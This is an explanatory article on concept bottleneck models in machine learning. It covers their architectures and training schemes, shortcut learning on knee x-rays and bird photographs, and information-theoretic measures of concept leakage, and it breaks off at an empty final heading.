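# Concept bottleneck models and the need to explain how they detect their concepts

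## What a concept layer explains and what it leaves unexplained

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first estimates a set of properties people can name, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. This design is meant to let users see which properties led to an answer and correct any wrong estimates. Systems from 2009 recognised faces and animals through named attributes, but neural networks that computed answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks and gave it its current name. Interest has grown quickly since then. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

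### From image to concepts to answer

In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and check for in an input. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it mathematically as a function that assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the property is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between indicate degrees.

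The part of the model that estimates these numbers is the concept predictor, written g. It takes the input x (all the pixels of an x-ray, say) and outputs k concept scores, one for each of k concepts. The label predictor, written f, takes those k scores and outputs the answer y. The whole model is the composition

y = f(g(x))

and the input has no other route to the answer. Two x-rays that receive identical concept scores therefore receive identical answers, however different they look. Some models pass the scores on as yes or no (hard concepts), others as probabilities or other continuous numbers (soft concepts).

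To build such a model, Koh and colleagues start from an ordinary network. They resize one of its layers to k units, one for each concept, and add a training penalty that grows as a unit's output gets further from its concept's label. Training requires images labeled with concepts as well as answers, but the finished model takes only an image as input.

Knab and colleagues say that concept bottleneck models usually offer "selective interpretability", because a high-capacity network detects the concepts while designers keep f simple enough to read, often by making it a linear or sparse model. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) are more critical in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, writing that the step from input to concept "remains a black box".

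That inequality matters because there are two different ways to explain a model, which NIST, the US standards agency, set out in 2021. A self-interpretable model, such as a decision tree or a linear regression, is its own explanation, because a person can follow an input through it step by step. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, such as a heat map that marks the "important" pixels of an x-ray. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that such an explanation is an output of the explanation method and may not match the model's internal reasoning.

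A concept bottleneck model with a linear f is readable by construction from the concept scores onward. Nothing in the design makes g readable, so explaining how g arrived at a score takes a post-hoc method, as with any other deep network. The design doesn't require f to be readable either. Koh and colleagues used a linear f for the bird task but a small three-layer network for the knee task.

### One knee, three scores

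Take an invented model that grades knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. Its three concepts are narrowing of the space between the bones of the joint, bone spurs, and sclerosis (hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage). Its label predictor is linear:

severity = 0.10 + 1.50 × narrowing + 0.90 × spur + 0.50 × sclerosis

For one patient's x-ray, g outputs scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.20. Each concept's contribution is its score times its weight.

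| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Bone spur | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Sclerosis | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Constant | | | 0.10 |
| **Severity** | | | **1.91** |

The severity rounds to grade 2, and narrowing supplies about three quarters of the concepts' total contribution. A radiologist who finds the joint space almost normal on the film can change the narrowing value from 0.90 to 0.10. The contribution of narrowing then falls to 0.15, the severity to 0.71, and the grade to 1. Researchers call such a change an intervention.

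Kůr and colleagues prove that when the output is a weighted sum of concept values plus a constant, three common rules for dividing credit among the concepts give the same shares, and the shares plus a baseline add up exactly to the output. In real models, the credit can be spread over many concepts. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) computed the shares for one photograph that their model correctly classified as a Baltimore oriole. White upperparts had the largest share at 6.04%, followed by yellow as the primary colour at 5.83% and a multi-coloured tail at 5.39%. In all, 38 concepts contributed. A user can read that list, but it doesn't give one main reason, as "grade 2, mostly because of the joint space" does.

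### Why was the narrowing score high?

The weight of 1.50 doesn't explain how g produced the score, because it applies only to g's output. Two different concept predictors could both output 0.90 for this x-ray. One might rely on the width of the gap between thigh bone and shin bone, and the other on a lettered marker that the clinic treating the patients with the worst knees puts in the corner of its films. The table above would be the same for both.

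Evidence from real x-rays makes the example more plausible. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which Koh and colleagues also used for their knee models. The network identified the clinical centre that had produced an x-ray with over 95% accuracy, and the centres differed significantly in their patients' demographics and outcomes. It predicted no concepts, so the result shows only that the cue is available in the images. But Koh and colleagues built their knee concept predictor on the same architecture. *RoentMod* lists x-ray markers, such as the one that indicates the patient's left side, among the well-established shortcuts that image models use on chest x-rays.

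So there are three separate things to ask about an explanation like the one in the table:

1. Which concepts drove the answer?
2. What in the input drove each concept score?
3. Does the score mean only what its name says?

The architecture addresses only the question of which concepts drove the answer. The other two questions are separate, because a model can do well on one and fail on the other. Suppose the narrowing score depends only on pixels of the joint, but is 0.90 when there is also a spur at the joint's edge and 0.85 when there is none. The score is based on the right part of the image, but it also carries information about the spur, which the word "narrowing" does not cover. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose instead that the model passes on only a yes or no for narrowing, and that the clinic's marker determines it. The output may match the radiologist's verdict on nearly every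 film, but it lacks grounding, meaning that it does not depend on the part of the image that shows the concept.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe the same two failures and note that either lets a model be more accurate than its concepts can explain.

Either failure also undermines the part of the explanation that looked safe, the step from concepts to label. "Grade 2, mainly because the joint space is narrow" is a true account of the model only if the 0.90 represents the joint space. With the marker-driven predictor, we can truthfully say only "grade 2, mainly because the first unit output 0.90", which doesn't help a doctor. Correcting the scores by hand also becomes less reliable because, as Saralajew and colleagues point out, f learns what a score means from the model's own scores. If the "curved beak" score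 has tracked the species as a whole, a person who inspects the beak and corrects the score gives f a number with a different meaning from the one f learned.

### The knees and the birds

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two datasets, both of which Koh and colleagues used in 2020.

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 of its x-rays from 4,172 patients, each showing one knee at one time. Their model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity on x-rays. The ten concepts are graded rather than yes-or-no, and they cover joint space narrowing, bone spurs and sclerosis on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Radiologists recorded most of them only for participants who reached at least grade 2 in one knee at some point. The researchers set those values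 to zero for everyone else. This made the two lowest grades nearly impossible to tell apart by their concepts, so the researchers merged the two grades, which gave the scale of 0 to 3 that the invented model also uses.

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers, who were not necessarily birders, marked the photographs for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, with one worker per photograph. The marks are noisy, since one person may call a belly red and another may call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", all of them get that label. They then dropped the attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts. Most later work uses this version.

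The two datasets label concepts differently. OAI has instance-level labels, which describe each x-ray separately, so two knees of the same grade can have different concepts. The processed CUB has class-level labels, which give every image of a species the same concepts, whatever the photograph shows. A crow whose wings are out of the frame is still labeled as having black wings. Furby and colleagues note that male and female mallards share one set of labels, even though they look quite different. Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the crowdworkers' original marks and found agreement on only about 82% of image-concept pairs.

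### Is accuracy enough?

One could doubt that the concept predictor g needs explaining. People trust a thermometer because its readings match a reference, and few of them could explain the physics. On this view, a concept predictor is also a measuring instrument, and it is fit to use if its scores agree closely enough with expert labels on images held back from training.

Koh and colleagues do not make the comparison with instruments, but their argument has the same form. They argue that interventions are valid to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones, and they estimate that alignment by concept accuracy on held-out data. A model with perfect concept accuracy on all possible inputs would be fully aligned. Their position is a serious one, since hospitals judge radiologists by the quality of their readings without examining how the visual cortex produced them. Human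 readings are also inconsistent. *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade* cites reliability figures of only 0.67 to 0.73 for specialists who grade the same knees twice.

High concept accuracy on a validation set does not establish high accuracy on "all possible inputs". Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed. Suppose a held-out set has 500 knees with narrowing and 500 without, and the clinic's marker appears on 475 of the first group and 25 of the second. A predictor that relies only on the marker is right 950 times out of 1,000, or 95% of the time. A predictor that measures the joint and makes ordinary mistakes might have the same accuracy.

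A defender of the instrument view can reply that this is bad calibration, and that g should be tested at several hospitals just as a thermometer is tested at several temperatures. At a hospital where the marker appears on half of the films in each group, the marker-driven predictor's accuracy drops to 50%, which reveals the problem. This works if the correlation breaks at the new hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* suggests that it may not break, because external data can contain the same shortcuts. An external test set alone may therefore fail to expose a badly behaved model.

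The opposing position is that accuracy, however carefully measured, cannot reveal that a model used the wrong evidence. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that accuracy on the final answer does not guarantee that the model detected its concepts faithfully. Saralajew and colleagues extend the argument to concept accuracy. When every image of a species has the same concept labels, a model that recognises the species can infer its concepts and score 100% without checking the beak or wings. A predictor that followed the crowdworkers' marks for each photograph would agree with these class-level labels only about 82% of the time, while bird models commonly report around 97%. Huang and colleagues show what may lie behind such a figure. When they removed the bird's head from one photograph, the probability a standard model gave the concept "grey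 forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

None of this shows that a post-hoc explanation would do better. *Mask of Truth* masked parts of medical images to expose shortcuts. For glaucoma detection, the performance figures showed no sign of shortcut learning. The explanation method could also miss a shortcut, because a model can depend on the correct region of the eye and still use the wrong feature within it.

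## How the main architectures carry information from input to answer

Two design choices largely determine how much information a concept score can carry beyond what the concept's name describes. The first is the form in which the score reaches the label predictor f, and the second is whether errors in the final answer help to train the concept predictor g. Researchers have tried most combinations of these choices, a few of them before deep networks became dominant.

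### Attribute classifiers in 2009

In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers, one for each describable property, such as "mustache" or "round jaw", on at least 1,000 labeled examples apiece. Each classifier gives a face a score between −1 and 1. A final classifier receives only the two faces' scores and compares them. This cut the error rate on a standard benchmark by about 24% relative to the best earlier method.

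Those attribute detectors were easier to inspect than a modern g in one respect. Each used at most six simple measurements, such as edge strength or colour, and each measurement came from a region of the face that the researchers had marked out by hand. Anyone could look up whether the "mustache" score used the mouth or the forehead. A deep network starts from all the pixels and has no comparable list of measurements and regions.

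In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which they had no training images. Their dataset covers 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, and a table records how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. The system learns to detect attributes from other data, then matches those it detects to the description of the new animal. Because people supply the link from concepts to label, it can't adapt to quirks in the detectors' scores. Later models lost this protection when they began to learn f from g's own output.

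### Three ways to train the two halves

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. The concept loss, L_C, adds up the gaps between the k concept scores and their labels, and L_Y is the gap between the predicted and the true answer. Every sum runs over the training examples, and c stands for an example's concept labels.

| Scheme | What g minimises | What f minimises | What f learns from |
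|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) | Human concept labels |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed | g's scores |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | The same sum, together with g | g's scores, while g adapts to f |

In the independent scheme, f learns to predict a knee's grade from the radiologists' concept labels. After training, it has to use g's scores instead, which it was not trained on and which contain mistakes. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training f on g's scores. If g usually gives badly narrowed joints only 0.6, f can learn that 0.6 means bad narrowing. It can also learn any other pattern in g's scores that predicts the grade. But g is trained only on concept labels, so nothing in its training pushes it to encode the grade in its scores.

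In joint training, errors in the answer change g as well as f, so g's concept scores can shift in whatever way helps f. The weight λ on the concept loss determines how strongly such shifts are penalised. Suppose a small distortion of the narrowing score would lower the answer loss by 0.05 and raise the concept loss by 0.20. With λ = 1, the total loss rises by 0.15, so training discourages the change. With λ = 0.01, the total falls by 0.048, so training encourages it. Koh and colleagues used these two weights, 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds, to get the most accurate answers they could while keeping concept accuracy high. The joint model approaches an ordinary network trained without concept labels as λ approaches zero, and the sequential model as λ grows without limit.

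The 2020 results are below. Error is the share of wrong predictions, and RMSE (root mean square error) is the typical gap between a prediction and the true value. The knee grades run from 0 to 3.

| Model | Bird species error | Knee grade RMSE | Bird concept error | Knee concept RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.435 | 0.034 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.418 | 0.034 | 0.527 |
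| Joint | 0.199 | 0.418 | 0.031 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.441 | 0.093 (probe) | 0.680 (probe) |

The standard network has no concept layer, so after training it, the researchers fitted linear probes, which are simple models that predict a concept from a network's internal activations. The probes made almost three times as many mistakes on bird concepts as the bottleneck models did, which is a good argument for training a network on concepts from the start if one wants to read them later.

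On the knee task, all three bottleneck versions did at least as well as the standard network, and the sequential one matched it with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, independent and sequential training raised the error more than six percentage points above the standard network's, and joint training removed roughly two thirds of that increase. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts concepts as a side task without routing the answer through them, and it had the lowest species error, 0.162. So the concept labels were useful to the bird model, but requiring the answer to go through them made it less accurate.

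The joint model recovered most of the loss. It may have detected the concepts better, since its concept error was slightly lower. It may also have encoded information about the species in scores that still fell on the correct side of the yes/no threshold. Accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both count as a correct "yes".

### Soft and hard scores

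In a soft model, f receives the continuous scores. For the birds, Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint models passed on logits, the unbounded numbers that a network converts into probabilities. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of about 4.6, and 0.999 to about 6.9. Both probabilities mean "almost certainly present", yet their logits differ by 2.3, as much as the logits for 0.50 and 0.91 do. Logits therefore let f respond to differences that a person would consider meaningless.

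Hard models pass on only a yes or no for each concept, which the simplest version gets by applying a threshold to the concept's score. In the invented knee model, the scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.20 for narrowing, spur and sclerosis become 1, 0 and 0, so the severity is 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60 instead of 1.91. An x-ray with scores of 0.51, 0.10 and 0.05 would also get 1.60.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses a subtler version that trains f and g separately on the true yes-or-no labels. For a new input, it treats g's scores as probabilities and averages f's answers over the possible combinations of yes and no, giving likelier combinations more weight. Each combination f receives is binary, but the average still depends on the exact probabilities. With the linear knee formula, the average is 1.91, the same as the soft model's answer.

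The name "hard" therefore slightly overstates what the mechanism does. Much of this version's protection against leakage comes from training g and f separately, because nothing rewards g for hiding the label in its probabilities and f has no chance to learn such a code. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that separate training also lowers accuracy, since the two halves can't exchange information during training.

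A yes-or-no format does little to limit the amount of information when there are many concepts. Eight binary values have 256 combinations, more than enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, and the bird models have 112 such values. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds that information can leak through hard concepts that are irrelevant to the task. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes Minimal CBMs, which are designed to limit what the scores contain through the training objective instead of the scores' format.

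### Concepts that depend on one another

The hard model of Havasi and colleagues has another weakness if it predicts each concept independently. Suppose an image is too blurry to show whether an animal has fur or scales, and g gives each a probability of 0.5. The model then assigns a probability of 0.25 to the animal having both and 0.25 to it having neither, so a hard f has to predict labels for animals that don't exist. A soft f can avoid this by learning that two scores of 0.5 mean "one or the other".

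Their remedy is an autoregressive concept predictor, which decides the concepts in a fixed order and uses each decision in the next:

p(c₁, c₂, c₃ | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂)

If the model draws "yes" for fur, the probability of scales can drop to zero. The model draws 200 complete sets of concepts for each input, passes each set to f and averages the answers. When a person corrects a concept, the model reweights the sets by how well they fit the correction, so even concepts earlier in the order can change.

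Concepts can be strongly correlated, as they are in the bird photographs. If mistakes on the 112 concepts were independent, an average error of 3.4% per concept would leave only about 2% of photographs without a mistake. When Havasi and colleagues replicated Koh's independently trained soft model, it got every concept right on 48% of photographs. The mistakes are concentrated in the same photographs, as one would expect from a predictor that tends to get the whole species right or wrong. Their ordinary hard model got every concept right on 68.0% of photographs, and their autoregressive model on 81.4%. Species accuracy rose much less, from 79.5% to 81.7%.

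The autoregressive design is slow, because each concept has to wait for the ones before it. On a hospital dataset, one pass through the training data took 173 seconds instead of 27. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the chain with a single probability distribution over all the concepts:

1. For each input, g outputs an average logit for every concept, plus a covariance matrix that records which logits tend to rise and fall together.
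2. The model draws a set of logits from the multivariate normal distribution that these numbers define.
3. It turns each logit into a probability and draws a yes or no from it.
4. f receives the yes-or-no values, and the model averages f's answers over many draws.

The covariance matrix also tells the model how to spread a correction. Suppose the average logits for a bird are −1 for "yellow primary colour" and 0 for "yellow crown", both with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A user who sees that the bird is mostly yellow moves the first logit to +1. The average for the crown then becomes

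0 + 0.8 × (1 − (−1)) = 1.6

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.83, up from 0.50. One correction has done the work of two.

The crown's score rose because yellow birds in the training data usually had yellow crowns, even though nobody has checked the crown in this image. This may well be a sensible guess, and people guess in the same way. But it makes it harder to tell what in the image drove a concept score, because the other concepts may have contributed to it. In the autoregressive design this happens on every input, whether or not anyone makes a correction.

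Stochastic models also differ from the hard models of Havasi and colleagues in their training. Vandenhirtz and colleagues train g and f jointly, using an approximation that lets errors in the answer flow back through the yes-or-no draws. This can push g to encode the label again, although only in binary values. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test with shuffled concept labels, in which a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should be right only 1% of the time on a set of 100 image classes. Hard models stayed at or near chance, while stochastic ones reached 5%. Joint training is one possible cause of this small leak. The paper's own model, like the stochastic ones, represents dependencies between concepts, but it showed no sign of leakage, so the dependencies are probably not the cause.

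### Vectors and unnamed units

All the designs so far send f one number per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, send a list of numbers, or vector, for each concept. They wanted to keep accuracy high when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it lacks information the answer requires. For each concept, the model computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". A scoring function reads both and estimates the probability p that the concept is present. The model then mixes them:

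concept vector = p × present vector + (1 − p) × absent vector

f receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. The user sees the probabilities.

Two invented knees show how the same displayed probability can accompany different contributions to the answer. Both have an "absent" vector of (0.0, 0.4), but the "present" vector is (1.0, 0.2) for knee A and (1.0, 0.8) for knee B. In this example, the scoring function ignores the number that differs, so it gives both knees a spur probability of 0.90. The mixed vector is then (0.90, 0.22) for A and (0.90, 0.76) for B. If f gives the two numbers weights of 1.0 and 0.5, the spur contributes 1.01 to A's severity and 1.28 to B's, while the screen shows "bone spur: 0.90" for both. If a doctor confirms the spur and sets p to 1, f receives the pure "present" vectors, which still differ.

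The extra number might usefully refine the concept by recording the size of the spur, but it might equally record the clinic. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see the extra capacity as an advantage and stress that the concept labels supervise it, because the concept's probability is computed from the same vectors. They also correct some concepts at random during training so that f learns to respond to corrections. But the labels only require the vectors to contain the concept, so the vectors can also contain other information.

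Hybrid models put the additional information in separate, unlabeled units alongside the k named concept scores, and f reads both. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trace this design to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). The unlabeled units form a side channel, a route by which information from the input reaches f without passing through the named concepts. An honest summary of a hybrid's answer would have to include the contribution of these units, which could be larger than that of any named concept.

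Havasi and colleagues also offer an optional side channel for their hard models, with 100 unnamed yes-or-no values for the birds. Users can turn the channel off when they want an answer that rests on the named concepts. The model then ignores what the image shows about the unnamed values and instead uses guesses from a small extra network, which learns to predict them from the named concepts alone. When the researchers withheld some concepts from training, the model with the channel on matched the accuracy of a soft joint model. With the channel off, it performed like a hard model built without one. The difference between the two settings directly measures how much the named concepts leave out, and an ordinary hybrid provides no such measure.

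| Design | What f receives for each input | Do errors in the answer train g? | Side channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent or sequential | Continuous scores | No | No |
| Soft, joint | Continuous scores | Yes | No |
| Hard | Yes-or-no values | No | No |
| Autoregressive | Yes-or-no values, each dependent on earlier ones | No | No |
| Stochastic | Yes-or-no values from correlated logits | Yes | No |
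| Hard or autoregressive with optional channel | Yes-or-no values plus unnamed ones | Yes, through the unnamed values | Yes, with an off switch |
| Concept embedding | One vector per concept | Yes | Yes, inside the vectors |
| Hybrid | Scores plus unnamed units | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in the last column means only that the model has no separate route, and its named scores can still leak information. The entry for embedding models is also open to dispute. Someone who counts everything in a spur vector as part of the concept "spur" would put "no" there, but "spur" would then no longer mean what the radiologist means by it.

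The table leaves out designs that change where concepts come from, such as models that restrict each concept to a region of the image and concept layers added to a network after training. These designs still have to pass an input to f, and the same questions apply to that input.

### Other readable steps between input and answer

The intermediate that people can read can also be a map instead of a set of named scores. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional eye scans and recommends how urgently a patient needs a specialist. One deep network turns the scan into a tissue map, which assigns every point to one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, a fluid or an image artefact. A second deep network produces the diagnosis and referral from this map alone.

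In Koh's terms, the training was sequential. The map network learned from 877 scans that people had partly outlined by hand, and the referral network then learned from the maps that the first network produced for 14,884 further scans. On 997 test patients, the system gave the wrong referral 5.5% of the time. A single network that predicted referrals directly from scans had the same error rate, so using the map did not measurably reduce accuracy.

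Unlike a linear f, the eye system's step from map to referral is a deep network that nobody can follow by eye. But the map shows where the system found each tissue, and a doctor can check it against the scan. This helped when the researchers tried scans from another manufacturer's device. The referral error jumped to 46.6%, and the maps showed that the first network had interpreted the unfamiliar texture as additional layers of the retina. The researchers retrained that network with 152 scans from the new device and left the second one unchanged, and the system then made 4 errors in 116 patients. A concept score of 0.90 doesn't show where in the image the model found the concept, so a similar fault in g would be harder to spot.

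Prototype networks use resemblance to examples as the intermediate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which they also tested on the CUB birds. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, converts a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. The model stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, and each prototype is the feature vector of a patch from a training photograph. For each one, the model finds the closest cell in the grid and turns the squared distance d² into a similarity score:

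similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. The closer the match, the higher the score. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against the head of another clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A linear layer weights all the scores and adds them up for each species.

The answer has to pass through these scores, and Chen and colleagues rightly stress that the model uses the comparisons it displays. The "simile" classifiers in Kumar's system were a forerunner of the idea, scoring how closely a person's nose, for example, resembled that of a particular reference person. A prototype's similarity score doesn't show in what respect two patches are alike. It reflects the distance between feature vectors computed by a deep network, and two heads might be close because of their stripes, their colour or the light.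 *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a way to explain the prototypes after training. So a design that its creators contrasted with post-hoc explanation ended up needing one for the step from image to score, as a concept bottleneck model does. Prototypes also have no names, so people don't have to label concepts, but they have nothing to mark as correct or incorrect.

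Written reasoning from a language model looks more readable than any of these because it consists of ordinary sentences. The model produces the reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same network then produces the answer. When producing the answer, it can use the written steps, the original question, and the internal activations it computed while processing both. Information can therefore reach the answer without passing through the written steps. In the table's terms, the question is a side channel that is open by default.

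A developer could make the answer depend on the written steps by giving a second model only those steps and not the question, much as the referral network in the eye system receives only the map. It would still be uncertain whether the text means what it appears to mean, because the sentences usually have no training labels like the radiologist's verdict for "bone spur".

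## What theory says a concept score can carry besides its concept

A knee model's narrowing score may also reflect bone spurs. Information theory can measure how much, in bits, and show when that amount must be zero.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If a bird is equally likely to belong to either of two species, its species has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no answer identifies it. For 200 equally likely species, the entropy is about 7.6 bits. If the species is certain, the entropy is 0.

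The conditional entropy H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows C. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that C brings:

I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Suppose a bird is equally likely to belong to any of four species, two of which have black wings. The species has an entropy of 2 bits. Looking at the wings leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the concept "black wings" carries 1 bit of information about the species.

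Below, X is the input, Y the correct answer, C the true concept labels and Ĉ the scores that g computes.

### The assumption that the concepts are enough

A bottleneck costs no accuracy if the concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the answer. In symbols, Y is independent of X given C, or

I(Y; X | C) = 0

Anyone who has the true concepts would then gain nothing from the image. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that concept bottleneck models rely implicitly on this assumption, and that it often fails in real problems.

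A concept score can carry information besides its concept when the concept set is incomplete. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't record, so two patients can have the same concepts and need different treatments. If the input contains any hint of the spread, training the model to predict the treatment rewards the concept predictor g for encoding that hint in the tumour-grade score.

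*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete concept sets are normal, because labelling many concepts for every example is expensive and designers can't easily tell in advance which concepts a task will need.

A designer can check for completeness by training a classifier on the true concept labels alone. When Parisini and colleagues did this for the CUB birds, the classifier identified every species correctly. Its accuracy fell to 83.6% when they removed a significant fraction of the concepts. The perfect score is due in large part to class-level labelling, which makes the 112 labels work like a code for the species.

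### Leakage in bits

Earlier work described leakage loosely, as unintended information in the concept scores. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

This is how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the true concepts.

A model whose only concept is "black wings" might always give a score of 0.90 to one black-winged species and 0.99 to another that is equally common.

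| What f receives | Species A | Species B | Remaining uncertainty | Information about species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concept | Yes | Yes | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Soft score | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The true concept is "yes" for every bird, so H(Y | C) is 1 bit. The soft score removes all of that uncertainty, so leakage is 1 bit. Concept accuracy is 100% in both rows, and a user would reasonably read either 0.90 or 0.99 as "black wings, almost certainly".

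Leakage can also be partial. If each species received the other's score one time in ten, the soft score would leak 0.53 bits and leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

The hard concept leaks nothing here because both scores round to the true value. If g wrongly output "no" for every bird of species A, the hard concept would also carry the full bit, but the problem would be visible because concept accuracy would drop to 50%.

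Because g computes Ĉ from X alone, the scores can't contain more about the answer than the input does:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) ≤ I(Y; X | C)

So if the independence assumption holds, leakage in this sense is zero whatever g does. But an individual score can still carry information beyond its own concept. In the processed CUB data, the 112 true labels determine the species, so H(Y | C) is zero. A "black wings" score with a different value for each of the 200 species would have zero leakage, because the definition compares the scores with the whole set of true concepts. A user reading that one score would still be badly misled about what it represents.

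The definition also counts information in the scores whether or not f uses it. A linear f might ignore the difference between 0.90 and 0.99, and the leakage would still be 1 bit.

With real data, researchers must estimate these quantities. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* trains one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. The estimate is the second classifier's improvement in average log-probability over the first. A few of the paper's estimates are negative, which is impossible for the quantity itself. These estimates depend on how well the two classifiers learn and how well calibrated their probabilities are, so a small value is weak evidence that a model has no leakage.

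### Leakage about the answer and about other concepts

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage one concept at a time, and they separate extra information about the answer from extra information about other concepts. For concept i, the concept-to-label score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

CTL is the information the predicted concept carries about the answer, minus the information the true concept carries, divided by the total uncertainty about the answer. For the two black-winged species, it is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. CTL also covers the case that the joint definition missed. If "black wings" is true of half of 200 equally common species, the true label carries 1 bit about the species. A score with a different value for each species carries 7.6 bits, so CTL is (7.6 − 1) / 7.6, or about 0.87.

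The interconcept score does the same for a pair of concepts, i and j:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)))

Subtracting the second term allows for concepts that really do go together, as spurs and narrowing often do.

Suppose instead that half of all knees have narrowing and half have a spur, independently. The spur score is always exactly right. The narrowing score is 0.10 for normal joints, 0.85 for narrowed joints without a spur and 0.90 for narrowed joints with one. The narrowing score indicates whether there is a spur only when the joint is narrowed, so the two scores share 0.5 bits of information, although the true concepts share none. The narrowing score has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the spur score has 1 bit, so ICL is 0.5 / √1.5, or about 0.41.

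Averages of these scores over all concepts, or all pairs, can describe a whole model, but a low average can have more than one explanation. Suppose the "black wings" score also encodes one yes-or-no feature of the image, the "long tail" score encodes another, and the species depends on whether the two features match. Neither score alone gives any information about the species, so CTL is zero, yet a nonlinear f could combine them to predict the species correctly every time. The joint definition would detect this combined information if the true concepts didn't already determine the species.

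A model can also have low leakage scores partly because it barely uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000 for one architecture, and explains that this model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) turns the concept-to-label score into a training penalty. The penalty squares the difference instead of cutting it off at zero, so it also discourages concept scores that contain less information about the answer than the true concepts do.

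### Sufficient but not minimal

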